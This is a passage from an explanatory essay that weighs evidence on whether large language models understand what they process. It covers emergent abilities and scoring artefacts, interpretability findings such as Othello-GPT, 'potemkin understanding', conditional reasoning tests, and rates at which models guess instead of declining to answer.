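Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. For example, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. If abilities do arise this way, developers cannot tell from a model's failure at a task whether they are close to success.

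Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten words and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each word is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each word is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong words |
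|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Per-word accuracy rises by about ten points from each model in this table to the next, but the score for whole answers stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would have a 91 percent chance of scoring zero, so a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

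Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, involved one of two scoring rules that give no partial credit, exact match or multiple choice.

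Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation for the jumps in performance, partly because some jumps remained under measures that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues add that scoring by the number of correct digits can overstate a model's ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

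Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. They trained many models at each size from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even under smoother scoring. The probability of success rose gradually with size. Suppose 10 percent of small models and 90 percent of large ones learn a task. Someone who trains one of each will see the small one fail and the large one succeed 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which looks like a sudden jump in ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the moment in training when a model learns which earlier words it needs for a task. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

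The scoring rule probably explains much of the jump in arithmetic, but some abilities seem to appear abruptly in an individual model. Goertzel and Wigmore argued that an unfinished general system might show almost nothing on tests. The ten-word example shows how this could happen even while every part of the system is improving. Scoring the parts separately could reveal that improvement.

### What researchers found inside the models

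High scores cannot show how a model gets its answers, so some researchers examine the network itself. Beckmann and Queloz organise these findings by the three levels of understanding described earlier: having concepts, tracking the state of the world, and grasping principles.

The evidence that language models have concepts includes a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears when the input mentions the bridge, in various languages, or shows a picture of it. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about Claude's physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, as a concept should. It also connects words with pictures, which is some evidence of grounding.

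The best evidence that language models can represent the state of the world comes from a small model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the current position. Othello-GPT still proposed legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. The researchers could tell from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

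This is a situation model of a very small world. Winograd had to program SHRDLU's model of its blocks, but Othello-GPT developed its model of the board just by learning to predict moves. Near the end of a game, it seemed to rely less on this model, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were then good enough. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that success on a closed board with complete information does not guarantee success in the open world.

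Their example of a principle is a tiny network that learned clock-like addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112. The answer to 55 + 71 is then 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. Researchers found that it was treating each number as an angle on a circle and combining the angles with standard formulas such as:

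cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network never needed a separate step for subtracting 113.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat word patterns. But Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some very shallow, that run side by side. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model combined an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the answer ends in 5. In logic problems, mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences sound can outweigh one that tracks the form of the argument. People make similar mistakes, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding them.

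In another experiment, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few kinds of input. The model became worse at reciting memorised text and at answering questions without documents, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions from documents. The ability to recall facts, which quiz questions mostly test, is thus partly separate from the ability to work with a text.

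### Defining a concept and using it

If different mechanisms handle different tasks, a model might explain an idea well and still use it badly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this "potemkin understanding", after the same sham villages that Winograd had in mind in 1991. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, though it recognises this when asked.

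Their argument starts from human exams, which can include only a few questions on each concept. A few are usually enough to tell whether someone understands it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, a good exam result doesn't justify concluding that it understands the concept.

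Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40 percent of the time when asked to edit one. When asked whether examples fit a concept, they misclassified about 27 percent. The published failure rate for this task is 55 percent because it doubles the errors, so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100 percent.

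The main weakness of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is that it has no human score. They assume that anyone who can define a concept can also use it, and they support this with examples of mistakes that people would not make. But many students who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would write a poor one. Without human results on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to machines.

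The newest models in the study were DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which far stronger ones have since replaced. When asked whether its own examples fitted the concept, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as consistent as o3-mini, but it was no better than average at producing examples and worse than average at editing them. Training in reasoning may therefore have removed the contradictions before it removed the mistakes.

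### Everyday uses of "if"

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," and nobody has mowed the lawn. Asked whether Paul got the money, most people say no, because they take "if" to mean "only if". In another item, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." Many people conclude that there is pizza anyway.

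Neither conclusion follows from logic alone. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so when A is false, B can be either true or false. People draw these conclusions by also considering why someone would say the sentence, as in the fifth requirement.

| | Concluded that Paul got no money | Concluded that there was pizza |
|---|---|---|
| People | Over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
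| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |

Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, mostly followed the logical rule. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, read nearly every "if" as "only if". That reading fits the lawn example, but in the pizza example it wrongly implies that whether there is pizza depends on whether John is hungry. Models trained for reasoning did no better than the rest.

The scores overstate the models' failure. The question was what is true "based on what Mary says", which resembles a logic exercise, and "we can't tell" is a defensible answer that was marked wrong. People also disagreed about the pizza example. Llama 3.3 scored much higher than GPT-5, which is odd because GPT-5 is stronger at most tasks. It is more telling that people changed their interpretation to suit the sentence, while most models applied one rule throughout.

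Morosi and colleagues ran these tests in October and November 2025, and newer models have since surpassed all the ones they used. A better test of current models would put the sentence into a real request. For example, a user might say, "If you get hungry while I'm out, there's pizza in the oven," and later ask what is left to eat. The model should mention the pizza.

### Knowing when not to answer

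Watson separately estimated its confidence in an answer and normally buzzed only if the estimate was above about 50 percent. Language models can produce such estimates too. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which models judged whether their own answers were true. This worked better than other methods only in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. But a chatbot has no separate step for deciding whether to answer, and its training largely determines whether it admits ignorance.

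The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have declined. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. In 2010, Watson attempted 70 percent of clues and got 85 percent of those right, so out of 100 clues it was wrong on 10.5 and silent on 30. By the same measure, its rate was 26 percent (10.5 / 40.5).

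| System | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Watson, 2010 | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and those for the other language models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The questions were not *Jeopardy!* clues, so the comparison with Watson is loose. A system can also get a low figure by declining too often, and the figure doesn't measure how many questions a system gets right. Even so, two of the most capable models of late 2026 guessed about twice as often as Watson. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher overall than Gemini 4 Argon but guessed more, so greater ability does not by itself make a model more cautious.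 Watson was cautious because wrong answers lost money in *Jeopardy!*, and developers could reward models for the same restraint.

### Beyond question answering

As of late 2026, answering questions is a small part of what language models do. They also work as agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with tools, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

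In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

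These achievements partly address the worry about potemkins. A model that could define a mathematical concept but not use it could not complete a long proof, because the checker would reject the faulty steps. But the checker also lets a model discard its mistakes and try again. In ordinary conversation, no program can confirm that a coworker's remark about a burnt hamburger was a suggestion to eat elsewhere. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes the models' advance as a step change on text problems that a computer can mark automatically. Their progress in understanding a speaker's intentions is harder to measure.

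The first two requirements are no longer serious obstacles, at least in widely used languages. The third is largely met, since neither a person nor a model could spend a day changing a large program without keeping track of its parts. Grounding is partly met. Models can connect words with pictures, but Popescu-Belis sees many fundamental problems in connecting them to a robot's sensors and limbs. The fifth is met in many conversations but not reliably, judging by the tests of 2025 and 2026.

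The clearest gap is in lasting learning. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the mechanisms a model acquires in training are frozen when training ends. The model can still use new information in its input, and researchers have found one mechanism for this. If a text has mentioned "Michael Jordan" and "Michael" comes up again, one part of the network has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and another part uses that mark to make "Jordan" the likely continuation. This works for names the model has never seen before, but only while the earlier text is still in the input.

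Search and saved notes make up for much of this. When the treatment of metastatic lung cancer changed within a week, Watson needed new articles and new training cases. A current model with a search tool can read the new guideline and apply it to the next patient. If a user complains about the corner restaurant, a saved note can stop the model from suggesting it a month later. But the note helps only if the surrounding program retrieves it at the right moment, and it doesn't change the network itself. By contrast, a new employee needs fewer explanations after a year with the same colleagues, because what they have told her has changed how she understands what they say next.
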